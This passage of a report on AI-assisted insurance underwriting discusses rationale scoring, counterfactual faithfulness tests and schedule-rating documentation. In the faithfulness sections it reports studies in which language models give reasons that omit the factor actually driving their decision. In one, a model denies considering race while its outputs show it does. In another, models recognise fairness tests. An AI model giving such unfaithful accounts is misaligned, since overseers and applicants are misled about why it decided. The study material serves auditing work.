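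A simplified version that only counts words can score a wrong rationale above one that is roughly right. If the reference answer is "grocery area exceeds limit", the rationale "grocery area below limit" shares three of its four words and scores 3 / (2 × 2) = 0.75, even though it means the opposite. "Too much food space" is roughly right but shares no words, so it scores 0. The software researchers use now is much better at recognizing paraphrases, but it can still give a high score to two sentences that differ only in one number or the word "not". A rationale that gave the grocery area as 9,000 square feet instead of 7,000 would probably score almost as well as the correct one.

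Retrieval raised the average similarity from 0.709 to 0.741, but the number of correct decisions fell from 493 to 488, which suggests that similarity can rise without an improvement in correctness. One likely explanation is that the model borrows wording from the retrieved guidebook passages, so its reasons sound more like the reference answers whether or not it applies the rule correctly. An average similarity of 0.779 also doesn't mean that 78 percent of the rationales were right, because no score separates right reasons from wrong ones.

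Such a score barely reflects the details that legal sufficiency depends on, such as the specific information and sources that Massachusetts law generally requires insurers to give on request. "The roof is in poor condition" may be close in meaning to "a photograph taken by the insurer's vendor on 3 March shows missing tiles", but it omits the specific defect and the source.

An insurer could instead grade each part of a rationale separately. For the grocery, a checker would look for the total floor area, the share used for groceries, the product of the two, the limit and a source for each fact. A rationale with the wrong area would fail on that point instead of losing a few hundredths from its score. The checker could tell whether the stated reason is correct, but not whether it led to the recommendation.

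## Testing whether a written reason is the real reason

To find out whether a rationale gives the real basis for a recommendation, someone has to change a fact in the case and run it again. Researchers have long tested employers for discrimination by sending them job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. In 2024, American finance researchers used the same approach to test language models on mortgage applications.

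### The mortgage experiment

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, took 1,000 real loan applications and made six versions of each, changing only the applicant's labelled race (Black or white) and credit score (640, 715 or 790). OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then recommended whether to approve the loan in each of the 6,000 versions and at what interest rate.

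The model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for applicants labeled Black than for otherwise identical applicants labeled white. Raising the credit score by one standard deviation (61 points) increased approvals by 4.3 percentage points, so labeling an applicant Black had about the same effect on approval as lowering the credit score by 120 points (61 × 8.5 / 4.3). The label also raised the recommended interest rate by 0.35 percentage points, about as much as lowering the credit score by 30 points.

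When the researchers told the model to "use no bias", the gap in approvals disappeared, but a 0.14 percentage point gap in interest rates remained. A lender that checked only approvals would have wrongly concluded that the label no longer mattered.

Only the race label differs within each pair, so the design shows that race influenced the model's recommendations. It does not show how a lender's finished system would behave, since lenders are not allowed to use race in underwriting and would probably not give it to their software. An August 2025 revision, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, reports a test that replaced the label with names associated with Black or white Americans. The gaps were smaller, at 1.3 percentage points for approvals and 0.10 for interest rates. Names can also suggest income or class, so this test isolates the effect of race less well.

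The study did not test written reasons, because the prompt limited the output to a 1 or 0 and an interest rate. If GPT-4 Turbo had explained its decisions, an explanation that omitted race would have been incomplete wherever the race label changed the result, even if every statement in it was true. When asked separately whether it would discriminate, the model replied that it did not consider personal characteristics, but its recommendations contradicted this.

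The revised version contains one accidental test of a stated reason. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus answered nearly every application labelled white but only 74 percent of those labelled Black. When its replies had no length limit, it often wrote that it was uncomfortable because the application mentioned race. The applications labelled white also mentioned race, so this reason can't explain the difference.

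### Newer models

The 120-point figure is for one model from early 2024. Across the eight models Bowen and colleagues tested that year, the approval figure averaged 52 points, although all eight recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants.

Later experiments give different results. Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, asked 18 recent models to rate applications for a $10,000 unsecured loan from 0 to 100. On average, the models rated Black applicants 0.94 points higher than identical white applicants, though Claude Sonnet 5 rated Black applicants lower. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five current models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, using names to signal race and gender. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction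 for multiple testing. Neither experiment used the original mortgage prompt, so they cannot show that newer models treat mortgage applicants more fairly. Both collected only numbers, so they provide no evidence about written reasons.

The closest insurance study, *Beyond the Binary* (Huang, Shamim and colleagues, 2026), concerns claims rather than underwriting. It had six models assess 1,388 vehicle claims while varying the claimant's recorded gender and whether the prompt included a name and a description of the accident. With all the information included, no model treated men and women significantly differently. But when the prompt included a name, GPT-4o predicted $128 to $288 more for claimants whose gender was "Not Specified". Without the name, that difference disappeared and the model favoured non-binary claimants over men. GPT-4o had seven significant differences and GPT-5 had one.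 An insurer should therefore test the exact prompt its underwriters use, and test again whenever the prompt or model changes.

The insurer should also make the test hard to recognize. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models one application under four different names, side by side, and later asked what the request was for. The models identified it, in their own words, as a bias or fairness test 89 percent of the time. When the applications also differed in quality, the rate fell to 2 percent. An insurer can submit the two versions separately, among ordinary cases.

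### Adding the reasons to the test

To turn the mortgage design into a test of faithfulness, the insurer asks for a written rationale with every recommendation. It then takes the pairs in which the recommendation changed and counts how many rationales give the altered fact as a reason:

disclosure rate = changed pairs that cite the fact / all changed pairs

Suppose an insurer submits 200 shop applications twice, changing only the postcode, and the recommendation changes in 30 of the pairs. In 12 of those 30, at least one of the two rationales cites the postcode, so the disclosure rate is 40 percent. In the other 18, an underwriter who read either rationale would not learn that a different postcode would have changed the recommendation. Even if the postcode is a legitimate rating factor, the rationale should mention it.

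The 40 percent is a rough estimate, because with only 30 changed pairs the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 25 to 58 percent. Some recommendations may also have changed by chance between runs. The insurer can measure this by submitting the same 200 applications twice, unaltered. If 10 recommendations change, perhaps only 20 of the original 30 changes were due to the postcode, and the disclosure rate could be as high as 12/20, or 60 percent.

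The insurer should also check the 170 unchanged pairs. If the rationales cite the postcode in 68 of them, that is 40 percent, the same rate as in the changed pairs, so a mention of the postcode does not help a reader tell when it was decisive. A model that listed every field on the application would have a disclosure rate of 100 percent, but its rationales would not show which fields affected the decision.

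The postcode may have raised the risk score without pushing it over the threshold for refusal, so an unchanged recommendation does not prove that the postcode had no influence. In the mortgage experiment, Meta's Llama 3 models approved 99 to 100 percent of loans, so approval rates could hardly differ by race, but the recommended interest rates did. The insurer should therefore compare scores and prices as well as decisions. Even then, the test can miss a fact's influence if another fact is enough to produce the same result, as with the customer in the *Safeco* example who had both recent accidents and poor credit.

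A clean result also covers only the conditions tested. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, a preliminary draft, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) found no racial gap in the mortgage decisions of several models that anyone can download and inspect. But the models' internal calculations still differed between applicants with Black and white names. When the researchers amplified that difference and added it back at certain stages, they reversed nearly all the decisions in some tests. They added at least five times the average difference, so an ordinary change of name would not have this effect. They also found that rewording the prompt or slightly retraining the model could bring the bias back, and an insurer might do either for unrelated reasons.

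### How often models mention what influenced them

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated a test of whether a model's written reasons are its real reasons. They had seven models decide on job applications, university applications and up to 2,500 synthetic loan applications, and write out their reasoning. Another language model suggested facts that might matter and prepared versions of each application with and without them. The researchers flagged a fact if it significantly shifted the decisions but the models cited it in their reasoning in no more than 30 percent of the cases where the decision changed.

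Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion. Of the responses where the decision changed, only 12.4 percent mentioned religion. Google's Gemma 3 27B had an approval rate 4.8 points higher for applications that suggested good English and 4.4 points higher for those with a formal tone, and its responses mostly didn't mention these factors either. If an underwriting assistant had a similar bias, a shopkeeper could get a worse result because of a broker's writing style, and the file would not show this.

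The method discards any fact that models cite more often, so these figures are not average disclosure rates. Models also differ greatly. GPT-4.1 mentioned one race-related fact in 6 percent of its ordinary responses, while xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned it in 67.5 percent. Grok sometimes added that such details were irrelevant to the loan, and Arcuschin and colleagues count even these denials as disclosure. An insurer should count them separately, because if the fact did change the decision, a denial misleads the reader more than silence would.

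The marking is also imperfect, since the language model used to check whether a response cited a fact agreed with human annotators on 84 of 100 samples. Arcuschin and colleagues also instructed a model to favour certain applicants and conceal that preference. Their method detected 85 percent of these hidden preferences.

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, are not clearly better at disclosing what influenced their decisions. Arcuschin and colleagues compared one, QwQ-32B, with an ordinary model from the same family on the loan applications and found the same number of undisclosed influences in both. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier study that found reasoning models substantially more faithful than ordinary ones. That study tested only whether models disclosed a user's suggested answer on a standard set of exam questions, which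 are further from underwriting than loan decisions are.

Short reasons may reveal even less. In *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, Gillani and Baig (2026) asked seven models, most of them small, to choose one of five fictional doctors and explain the choice in a sentence or two. A female name raised a doctor's chance of selection by 2.5 percentage points, but no more than 0.03 percent of the reasons mentioned gender or ethnicity. Since changing a doctor's name from male to female changed at least 2.5 percent of the recommendations, reasons that accurately reported gender's influence would have mentioned it roughly eighty times as often.

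*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it omits a hint that influenced the answer. It also points out that a model may mention a hint while checking its answer even though the hint played no part in the reasoning. The argument about omission is fair for minor influences, since no short rationale can list everything. It is weaker when a single fact reversed the decision, because an applicant or examiner would want to know that fact first.

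A hidden influence can also appear in the rationale under another description. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found biases in how models judge whether mortgage applicants with non-English names are foreign. If a rationale cited doubts about residency that came only from the name, the test should not count the name as disclosed. The insurer needs to write such rules before it starts counting disclosures.

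### The same figure can support either answer

In one test, Arcuschin and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 two versions of a loan application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model refused one and approved the other. It cited the debt-to-income ratio accurately both times, but treated it as a decisive problem in the refusal and wrote in the approval that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed it.

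Citations to an insurer's guidebook have the same weakness. A long guidebook usually contains some passages that favour an applicant and others that count against them, so a model that produced its answer for other reasons can still accurately cite a passage that supports that answer.

The insurer can test whether a passage mattered by altering it in a copy of the guidebook. For example, if the copy raises the grocery limit from 5,000 to 7,000 square feet, a shop with 6,000 square feet of groceries should no longer fail for that reason. If the model still recommends declining the shop and now cites the building's age, the grocery limit was not decisive. The age may have been a sufficient reason all along, or the model may be justifying an answer it reached on other grounds, so the insurer has to vary the age as well. Deleting the passage is a less reliable test, because the model may still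 apply a similar rule it learned in training.

### People also give reasons after the fact

Human underwriters may do the same thing. An underwriter might dislike a shop because of its neighbourhood, then search the guidebook for another reason to refuse it. Gillani and Baig cite an American experiment in which résumés with the names Emily or Greg received 50 percent more callbacks than identical résumés with the names Lakisha or Jamal. Few employers would have given the name as their reason. Insurers have never had to prove that an underwriter's written reasons are the real ones, so it may seem unfair to demand this of software.

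This is a good argument against treating human reasons as a gold standard, but it is a weak argument for leaving models untested. Bowen and colleagues point out that a researcher can get two independent judgements of the same loan from one model, whereas a human underwriter might remember the first. Huang and colleagues add that a biased model would apply its bias to every claim it handles, while one adjuster's bias affects fewer people. The test is therefore easier to run on a model, and a hidden influence in a model can do more harm.

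A reason can justify a decision without having caused it. A mathematician who guesses a theorem and proves it a year later has a valid proof, although the proof did not lead to the guess. Likewise, a refusal is justified if the stated fact is true, the rule was in force and the rule requires refusal. If the guidebook excludes every shop with more than 5,000 square feet of groceries, the insurer must refuse a shop with 6,000, whatever led the model to recommend refusal.

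This reply is much weaker when the rules leave room for judgement. If the guidebook lets underwriters accept an old building "where maintenance is good", the building's age can support a refusal but does not require one. The rationale shows that the insurer was allowed to refuse a shop, but not why it refused that shop and accepted a similar one. Even a strict rule can hide unequal treatment if the model doesn't apply it to shops in favoured areas. Each refusal would be justified on its own, and an examiner could find the pattern only by comparing files.

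### What a rationale can still be used for

A rationale that may not describe the cause of a recommendation is still useful wherever the reader can check it against something else.

| Use | Is an untested rationale enough? | What to check or do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a wrong fact in the file | Yes, for the facts it cites | Compare each fact with its source |
| Showing that the guidebook permits the decision | Yes | Check the rule, its version and the arithmetic |
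| Telling an applicant what would change the result | No | Rerun the case with that change |
| Showing that race or postcode had no influence | No | Run paired tests on many applications |
| Describing the procedure the software actually applied | No | Use coded rules or a readable model |

The last use matters most in law. The CJEU's judgment on automated decisions requires an explanation of the procedure actually applied, and the test in *Safeco* is whether the credit report made a difference to the price. Both concern what caused the decision, and a well-written justification does not establish that. A feature attribution, if someone can calculate one for the model, comes closer, but its values depend on the choice of reference.

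An underwriter can partly fix this problem by reading the documents and deciding independently. If the underwriter concludes that the grocery area is over the limit and refuses the shop for that reason, the insurer has a reason that a person considered, whatever led the software to its recommendation. If the underwriter only signs the software's text, the signature adds no evidence about why the insurer refused the shop.

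## How American commercial underwriters document departures from the filed price

An underwriter's signature is better evidence of review if the file shows what the underwriter examined. American commercial insurers have long kept such files for schedule rating, a practice in which an underwriter may lower the filed premium (a credit) or raise it (a debit) for features that the pricing formula misses. Washington State has had a rule on schedule rating since 1985.

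Schedule rating lets the underwriter adjust the premium for differences between businesses that the pricing formula leaves out. For a furniture workshop, the formula might use payroll, floor area and location, but not whether workers sweep up the sawdust. Schedule rating is separate from experience rating, which adjusts the premium for the customer's own past claims.

### What the underwriter may change

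The Missouri Code of State Regulations' *Rating Laws* (2023) lets insurers adjust commercial premiums for observable characteristics that the base rate doesn't reflect and that should affect future losses. The total credit or debit may not exceed 25 percent, but insurers may give up to another 10 percent credit for lower expenses. Before any expense credit, a filed premium of $10,000 can become anything from $7,500 to $12,500. Insurers may not move customers between affiliated companies to get around the limit, which a group like GEICO, with separate companies for different price levels, could otherwise easily do.

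The *Schedule rating plan rules* in the Washington Administrative Code list nine types of characteristic that an insurer may consider: management, the condition of premises and equipment, location and suitability for the business, fire and police protection, staff training and supervision, type of equipment, safety programmes, construction, and differences from the average hazards of the class. An underwriter could fit almost any hunch under the last type unless the file states what those average hazards are.

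An insurer's plan must assign numbers to such categories. The New Jersey Administrative Code's *Elements of plan* requires the plan to list each factor's maximum credit and debit, as well as the overall maximums. *Standards for commercial insurance rating plans*, in the same code, normally requires a factor's maximum credit and debit to be equal. An insurer therefore can't usually file a plan that only lowers prices, though its underwriters may still give far more credits than debits.

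The 25 percent limit is common but not universal. New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Rating plan rules and standards* sets it at 15 percent, while a Texas Department of Insurance table lists workers' compensation insurers with filed limits of 40 percent up or down. One customer can pay up to 1.35 times as much as another with the same filed premium under a 15 percent limit, and up to 2.3 times as much under a 40 percent limit.

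A credit is also only a discount from the insurer's own price. One insurer in the Texas table multiplies a standard estimate of claims costs by 1.565 to get its rate, and another multiplies it by 1.98. If the second gives its maximum credit of 40 percent, the employer pays about 1.19 times the estimate, which is less than the first insurer charges without a credit.

### What the file must hold, and when

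Missouri requires the evidence for a credit or debit to be in the file when the underwriter applies the adjustment. Insurers must keep that evidence for the policy term plus two calendar years. An underwriter can still choose a price first and look for support afterwards, but must find it before the price takes effect.

The *Schedule Rating Plan* that the Pennsylvania Compensation Rating Bureau (PCRB) provides for its member insurers has a similar rule for workers' compensation. No credit or debit can take effect before the insurer receives the supporting information, and the insurer and employer must both agree to any change during the policy term. If a favourable inspection report arrives eleven days after the policy starts, the insurer can't backdate a credit. If the report is unfavourable, the insurer can't add a debit until renewal unless the employer agrees. The employer can also ask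 for the documentation behind a proposed credit or debit, which is more useful than a summary of the reasons because the employer can check it for mistakes.

States differ in the evidence they expect. The New Jersey Administrative Code requires an inspection of the property before an insurer changes the premium. Rule text in the Florida Administrative Register accepts loss control reports, inspection reports, financial analyses, photographs and safety plans. The Michigan Office of Financial and Insurance Services' bulletin to insurers, *Schedule Rating Plans in Property and Casualty Programs* (2000), requires the file to show a score for every characteristic in the plan and a justification for each score. An underwriter therefore can't justify a 10 percent discount by citing only "quality".

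The Washington Administrative Code requires insurers to keep the documentation even if no credit or debit results. An examiner who suspects that an insurer favours certain customers needs those files, because the customers who received no credit or debit are the comparison group.

### A debit becomes a credit

Suppose a furniture workshop applies for a package policy with a filed premium of $10,000. The insurer's plan lets underwriters raise the premium (a debit) or lower it (a credit) by up to 10 percent for each characteristic and 25 percent in total. An AI tool recommends a 15 percent debit because a 2023 inspection report describes sawdust on the roof beams and the file contains no training records. The underwriter, M. Lind, orders a new inspection and gives a 5 percent credit.

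| Characteristic | Tool | Underwriter | Underwriter's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition of premises | +10% | −5% | Inspection of 8 September 2026 |
| Staff training | +5% | 0 | Certificates received 10 September |
| Total | +15% | −5% | |
| Premium | $11,500 | $9,500 | |

To justify a credit, the new inspection has to show both that the sawdust has gone and that the workshop is better than ordinary, because the filed rate is already based on an ordinary one. Showing only that the sawdust has gone removes the debit for the premises. If the filed rate already includes a discount for dust extraction, Lind can't give credit for it again.

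A deficient note might read: "Well-run account. Tool too harsh. 5% credit agreed with broker." An adequate one is longer:

> The tool recommended a 15% debit, with +10 for premises (sawdust on beams in the 2023 inspection) and +5 for training (no records). I changed premises to −5 because the inspection of 8 September 2026, photographs 4 to 9, shows extraction ducts on all six saws and no sawdust. Our standard for the class is a duct on the main saw only. I changed training to 0 because all nine operators have safety certificates, which is normal for the class. The total is a 5% credit, which makes the price $9,500. The broker reported a rival quote of $9,600 on 9 September. M. Lind, 14 September 2026.

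The first note, like a bare "underwriter's judgment", gives a later reader nothing to check. With the second, the reader can count the ducts in the photographs and disagree with the score. The underwriter also answers each of the tool's reasons in the second note, so the insurer can see that the tool relied on a three-year-old report. If this keeps happening, the insurer should stop the tool from using old inspections.

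Even in the second note, the underwriter doesn't explain why the ducts are worth 5 percent rather than 3 or 8. The insurer could settle this by giving the same 5 percent credit to every workshop with a duct on each saw. New York's rule lets insurers include fixed credits like this in their filed rates, such as credits for smoke alarms, so underwriters need no discretion over them.

The rival quote is a more serious problem. A competitor's price isn't a characteristic of the workshop, so it can't justify the credit, but Lind may have chosen $9,500 to beat $9,600 and then found support in the inspection report. The note would look the same either way. An examiner could compare workshops with similar inspection results. If those with rival quotes received average credits of 12 percent and the others 3 percent, the quotes probably influenced the price. The comparison works only if underwriters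 record rival quotes, and those who match competitors' prices have a reason to leave them out.

### When a senior underwriter must approve

Insurers can also set authority limits, which restrict how far an underwriter may depart from the filed price without approval. Suppose this insurer lets junior underwriters depart by up to 10 percent, requires a senior underwriter to approve anything larger, and allows no departure above 25 percent.

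Under this limit, a junior underwriter can give the 5 percent credit without approval, although the resulting price of $9,500 is $2,000 below the tool's recommendation. The same underwriter would need approval to apply the 15 percent debit the tool recommended, because it is further from the filed price. An insurer that wants a second opinion on large departures from the recommendation needs another limit, measured from the recommendation, which the table sets at 10 percentage points.

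| Decision | Premium | Approval under the filed-price limit | Approval under the recommendation limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the tool (15% debit) | $11,500 | Required | Not required |
| No credit or debit | $10,000 | Not required | Required |
| 5% credit | $9,500 | Not required | Required |
| 20% credit | $8,000 | Required | Required |
| 30% credit | $7,000 | Not allowed | Not allowed |

The insurer should apply both limits. The first controls departures from the price it filed with the regulator, and the second catches cases where the tool or the underwriter may be badly wrong. The senior underwriter should add a sentence about what they checked.

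Because the second limit requires underwriters to get approval to disagree, they may find it easier to accept bad advice. The insurer can reduce that temptation by also having senior underwriters review a random sample of accepted recommendations.

### Taking a credit away at renewal

A year later, another underwriter wants to remove the workshop's credit. If the filed premium hasn't changed, the price rises from $9,500 to $10,000. The Missouri Code of State Regulations requires the renewal notice to tell the customer that they can ask the insurer or its agent about the increase. The rule covers commercial casualty insurance, including the liability cover in a package policy. If the customer asks, the insurer has 10 days to give a clear and specific written explanation, and must keep both the request and the answer. A reply that the workshop "no longer qualifies" would hardly be specific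 enough.

In January 2000 the Missouri Code of State Regulations still required insurers to give customers written reasons for every credit and debit, whether or not they asked. The current version covers only renewal changes that raise the premium, so a new customer with a 15 percent debit can't use it to demand reasons. In Washington that customer could ask which factors led to the debit and then correct them. But Washington's rule doesn't mention customers who merely lose a credit.

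A fall in the filed premium can also hide the loss of a credit. If the workshop's filed premium drops to $9,400 and the insurer removes the credit, the customer pays $100 less than last year, but would have paid $8,930 with the credit. Missouri requires the notice if the changed factor has the effect of increasing the premium. An insurer could argue that the premium did not increase, while the customer could answer that removing the credit added $470.

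Neither state's rule expressly requires new evidence before an insurer removes a credit. Florida's rule is stricter because it keeps a credit or debit in place through later renewals and requires the insurer to document and justify any change. This is the better approach, because otherwise an insurer could use a credit to win a customer and withdraw it the next year even though nothing in the workshop had changed.

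### Files without evidence

The Michigan Office of Financial and Insurance Services issued its bulletin after finding in compliance audits that insurers were giving credits and debits without documentation or justification. When auditors asked for the documents behind a sample of policies, some insurers couldn't produce any. The office warned that such discounts looked arbitrary and might be unfairly discriminatory.

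The bulletin doesn't give the number of files in the sample or the share that lacked evidence, so it shows that the problem existed but not how common it was. It announced no fines and gave insurers three months to comply. The auditors had also seen plans with limits of 40 or 50 percent and no statistical support. With a 50 percent limit, one customer could pay three times as much as another with the same filed premium. Michigan therefore required insurers to support any limit above 25 percent with credible loss statistics.

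Penalties for misapplying filed rates vary widely. According to Insurance Journal's *Washington Insurance Commissioner Issued Fines Totaling $302K* (2024), Union Insurance paid $1,000 for using the wrong rating factors on three commercial package policies. Claims Journal (2009) reports that West Virginia ordered BrickStreet Mutual to refund $18.1 million to more than 6,000 policyholders, about $3,000 each, after a market conduct examination found that it had misapplied approved underwriting and rating rules. An insurer can make such errors without using schedule rating, so these cases are only a rough guide to what undocumented discretion might cost.

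A refund is a good remedy for an unsupported debit, because the customer gets the overcharge back. It does much less about unsupported credits, because the customers who received them paid too little, and similar businesses that received no credit are the ones with a grievance.

A sample of credited files wouldn't be enough to identify those businesses. If an examiner draws 50 of them and 10 lack evidence, the share of all the insurer's credits that lack evidence is probably between 11 and 33 percent. The sample provides no information about businesses that deserved a credit and didn't get one. Examiners also tolerate some errors, as they did in BrickStreet's handling of claims. This is sensible for occasional clerical mistakes, but a few missing notes would be more worrying if they all concerned one broker's customers.

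### Credits compared with claims

A credit can be too large even when the file contains good evidence for it. PCRB's *Schedule Rating 2025 Analysis of Experience* (2025) compared credits and debits in Pennsylvania workers' compensation with the claims that followed, for policy years 2006 to 2022. The average credit was 24 percent, but the claims justified a credit of only about 1 percent. Debits generally ranged from 20 to 25 percent and were close to what the claims justified.

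To find the justified credit, the bureau calculated the premium that would have given employers with credits the same ratio of claims to premium as employers without schedule rating. Suppose employers without schedule rating have claims of 60 cents per dollar of premium, and employers with credits have $5,940 in claims and would have paid $10,000 before the credit. A premium of $9,900 would give both groups the same ratio, so the claims justify a credit of 1 percent. With a 24 percent credit, the employers pay $7,600, and their claims come to 78 cents per dollar of premium.

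PCRB concludes that insurers largely identified the right businesses for credits and debits but overestimated how large the credits should be. The comparison is imperfect because some credits may reflect lower expenses, which claims don't measure, and because employers without schedule rating tend to have smaller policies. Still, the gap between 24 and 1 percent is very large, and one would expect a gap in that direction if underwriters gave credits to win business, though the bureau didn't test that explanation.

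Credits were also more common than debits in New York. The *Schedule Rating Program Report* (2022) from NYCIRB, the state's workers' compensation rating board, shows that 68.7 percent of the 100,888 schedule-rated policies from 2015 to 2020 received credits. This is weaker evidence that insurers were generous, because they used schedule rating on only 9.6 percent of eligible policies and may have chosen the safest employers.

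The Pennsylvania results matter for any system that relies on written reasons for overrides. A reviewer can check from one note that the ducts exist, but needs claims from many workshops to find out whether ducts justify a 5 percent credit. An insurer should therefore compare its underwriters' credits with later claims, as it would test a model's predictions.

### Using the same method for AI recommendations

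Insurers can easily apply much of this to AI tools. They can require evidence before an override takes effect, require a score for each characteristic, and limit the size of the change. They can also keep the files in which the underwriter changed nothing, as Washington requires for schedule rating.

But schedule rating measures departures from a formula, and these rules don't mention AI recommendations, which give the underwriter a second price to depart from. The workshop's file could satisfy Missouri's rule with the inspection report and a 5 percent credit, without recording the debit that the AI recommended. An examiner would then see the $500 change from the filed price but not the $2,000 difference between the underwriter's price and the AI's.

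If Lind had accepted the 15 percent debit, the insurer would still have needed evidence for it. Washington requires specific information that supports the rating decision, and "Recommended by the tool" doesn't describe the workshop. If a tool marked down a firm's management because of online reviews, for instance, the insurer would have to keep the reviews and be ready to tell the customer about the low management score.

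If underwriters accept nearly every debit the software recommends, an insurer may also find it hard to call the result schedule rating. The schedule-rating provisions in the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations cover credits and debits that depend on the individual underwriter's "informed judgment." If software effectively sets the amount, a regulator could reasonably treat the model as part of the pricing formula and ask the insurer to file it.

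Written reasons are also easier to produce than they were when states wrote these rules. Underwriters have always been able to choose a routine code such as "management: favourable" without much thought. A language model can now turn an inspection report into a note as detailed as Lind's, and could write a justification for an 8 percent credit as easily as for a 5 percent one. The insurer should have underwriters enter their own scores and evidence before any software drafts the note, and log the order of these steps.

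Schedule rating is a less useful model for overriding recommendations to accept or decline an applicant. An underwriter can change a price by 5 percent, but overruling a recommendation to decline reverses the decision, so a percentage limit has no obvious equivalent. An insurer could instead limit how much cover an underwriter may grant against the tool's advice. It would need a separate rule for underwriters who decline an applicant the tool recommends accepting, because a limit on cover does not protect that applicant.

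## What happens when people can overrule a model

An override can be wrong even when the file contains good evidence for it, as the oversized credits in Pennsylvania showed. Researchers have to compare decisions with later outcomes to find out whether human judgement improves on a model. Most of the experiments come from lending, where, as in insurance, an underwriter judges an applicant from a file, sets a price and learns the outcome later.

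### A car lender that split its applications

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) studies one of the ten largest car lenders in the United States, which buys its loans from dealers. After a customer chooses a car, the dealer sends the credit application to several lenders, and those interested bid for the loan. The dealer takes the bid that earns it the most on terms the customer will accept.

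Until the end of 2012, a human underwriter at the lender read each application, decided whether to bid and set the interest rate. The lender then launched software that could do all of this and kept its underwriters working alongside it. Each new application was randomly assigned, with equal probability, to the software or an underwriter. Jansen and colleagues report that about two million applications were assigned this way, resulting in 140,000 loans.

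The underwriters worked from the lender's guidelines and had no software recommendation to overrule. The experiment therefore tests the effect of replacing underwriters with software, which is what an insurer does when it introduces straight-through decisions.

The outcome measure was profit over the life of a loan:

profit ratio = (present value of payments and recoveries − initial investment) / initial investment

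Present value means that money received later counts for less. Recoveries are what the lender gets back after a default, mostly by selling the car. If the lender invests $16,000 and collects amounts with a present value of $20,000, the ratio is 25 percent.

About 58,000 of the loans were still running when the data ended in July 2019. Jansen and colleagues estimated these loans' future payments and defaults with a model they trained on the lender's older loans. The result doesn't seem to depend on these estimates, because the software's advantage was 2.5 percentage points among the 18,887 loans whose original term had ended, close to the 2.7 points for all loans.

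| Software compared with underwriters | All loans | After adjusting for borrower, car and terms |
|---|---|---|
| Profit ratio | +2.7 points | +2.4 points |
| Interest rate | +0.44 points | +0.29 points |
| Default rate | −1.6 points | −2.1 points |

Underwriters' loans had a profit ratio of 26.4 percent, so a gain of 2.7 percentage points is a relative gain of 10.2 percent. The relative drop in defaults is 6.8 percent. The 2020 working paper and the published article give the same two headline figures.

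The lottery made the applications comparable but not necessarily the loans, because only about 7 percent of applications became loans at this lender, and underwriters and software that bid differently may have won different customers. The experiment therefore compares two whole processes of choosing, pricing and winning business. Indarte (2021), in conference slides also titled *Rise of the Machines*, wanted to see the characteristics of rejected applicants too, because these would show whether the lender really assigned applications at random. The data do not include those characteristics. The two processes produced roughly equal numbers of loans, so the software did not earn its higher margin by making far fewer loans.

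### How much of the profit came from higher prices

The software charged borrowers more than underwriters did, but by a rough calculation, higher prices account for no more than half of the gap in profit. An earlier draft, *Human vs. Machine* (2020), puts the average loan at slightly more than $17,800 over 69 months. On such a loan, an extra 0.44 points of interest adds about $4.50 to a monthly payment of $423, or roughly 1 percent. Underwriters' loans brought in about $1.26 in present value for each dollar invested, so payments 1 percent higher would raise the profit ratio by about 1.3 points at most.

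The rest has to come mainly from fewer or less costly defaults. Higher interest usually makes a loan harder to repay, yet borrowers whose loans the software priced defaulted less often. Its prices probably followed risk more closely than the underwriters' did.

One reason is that underwriters sorted loans into risk tiers and charged everyone in a tier the same rate, while the software put the risk factors into an equation with weights from a regression. Suppose a tier covers borrowers whose chance of default is between 20 and 30 percent, and charges them all 19 percent interest. The lender will probably beat its rivals' offers to a borrower at 29 percent, for whom that rate is low, but a borrower at 21 percent will tend to find it expensive and go elsewhere. Even an underwriter who followed the guidelines perfectly would therefore end up with the riskiest borrowers in each tier.

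Some of the human shortfall may therefore be due to the tiers. The lender could have kept its underwriters and given them the equation, but the experiment did not test that combination. The winning model was a regression equation, which is about as easy to explain as the GLM behind a motor premium, so this result gives an insurer no reason to prefer software that it can't explain.

### Underwriters just below the limit

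The lender's guidelines required an exception and a higher rate for high-risk borrowers if the loan exceeded 125 percent of the car's value. These requirements made the bid less likely to win. Underwriters' loans clustered just below 125 percent.

Those loans turned out badly. At nearby loan-to-value ratios, the software's loans were 1.2 percentage points less likely to default within three years than the underwriters', a difference that could be due to chance. Just below 125 percent, the software's advantage was 8.0 points larger. According to Indarte, underwriters earned an average of $41 per contract, plus quarterly pay that depended on how their portfolio performed. The payment per contract gave them a good reason to get doubtful loans under 125 percent.

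Commercial insurers have similar limits. If junior underwriters may depart from the filed price by 10 percent without approval, an insurer should expect many credits of exactly 10 percent, and it can check this by counting them. Many credits at the limit don't prove that any one of them is wrong, but the insurer should compare those files with later claims first.

The software's lead was also larger for riskier borrowers. The table shows its profit advantage in percentage points, with borrowers sorted into thirds by credit score and by debt-to-income ratio.

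| Debt relative to income | High score | Medium score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.6 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Medium | 2.5 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| High | 2.4 | 3.5 | 5.3 |

The published abstract describes the software and the underwriters as performing similarly on low-risk, less complex loans. In this table the software is ahead throughout, even for borrowers with high scores and little debt, where it leads by 2.6 points, so "similar" seems to overstate the underwriters' performance.

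Jansen and colleagues attribute the pattern partly to people's limited capacity to analyse complicated cases. Indarte raised the possibility that complicated loans are easier to manipulate, and suggested checking whether the clustering below 125 percent was worse among them. A better tool would help underwriters who can't weigh twenty facts at once, but an insurer would also need to change its pay scheme to stop underwriters from bending the rules to win business.

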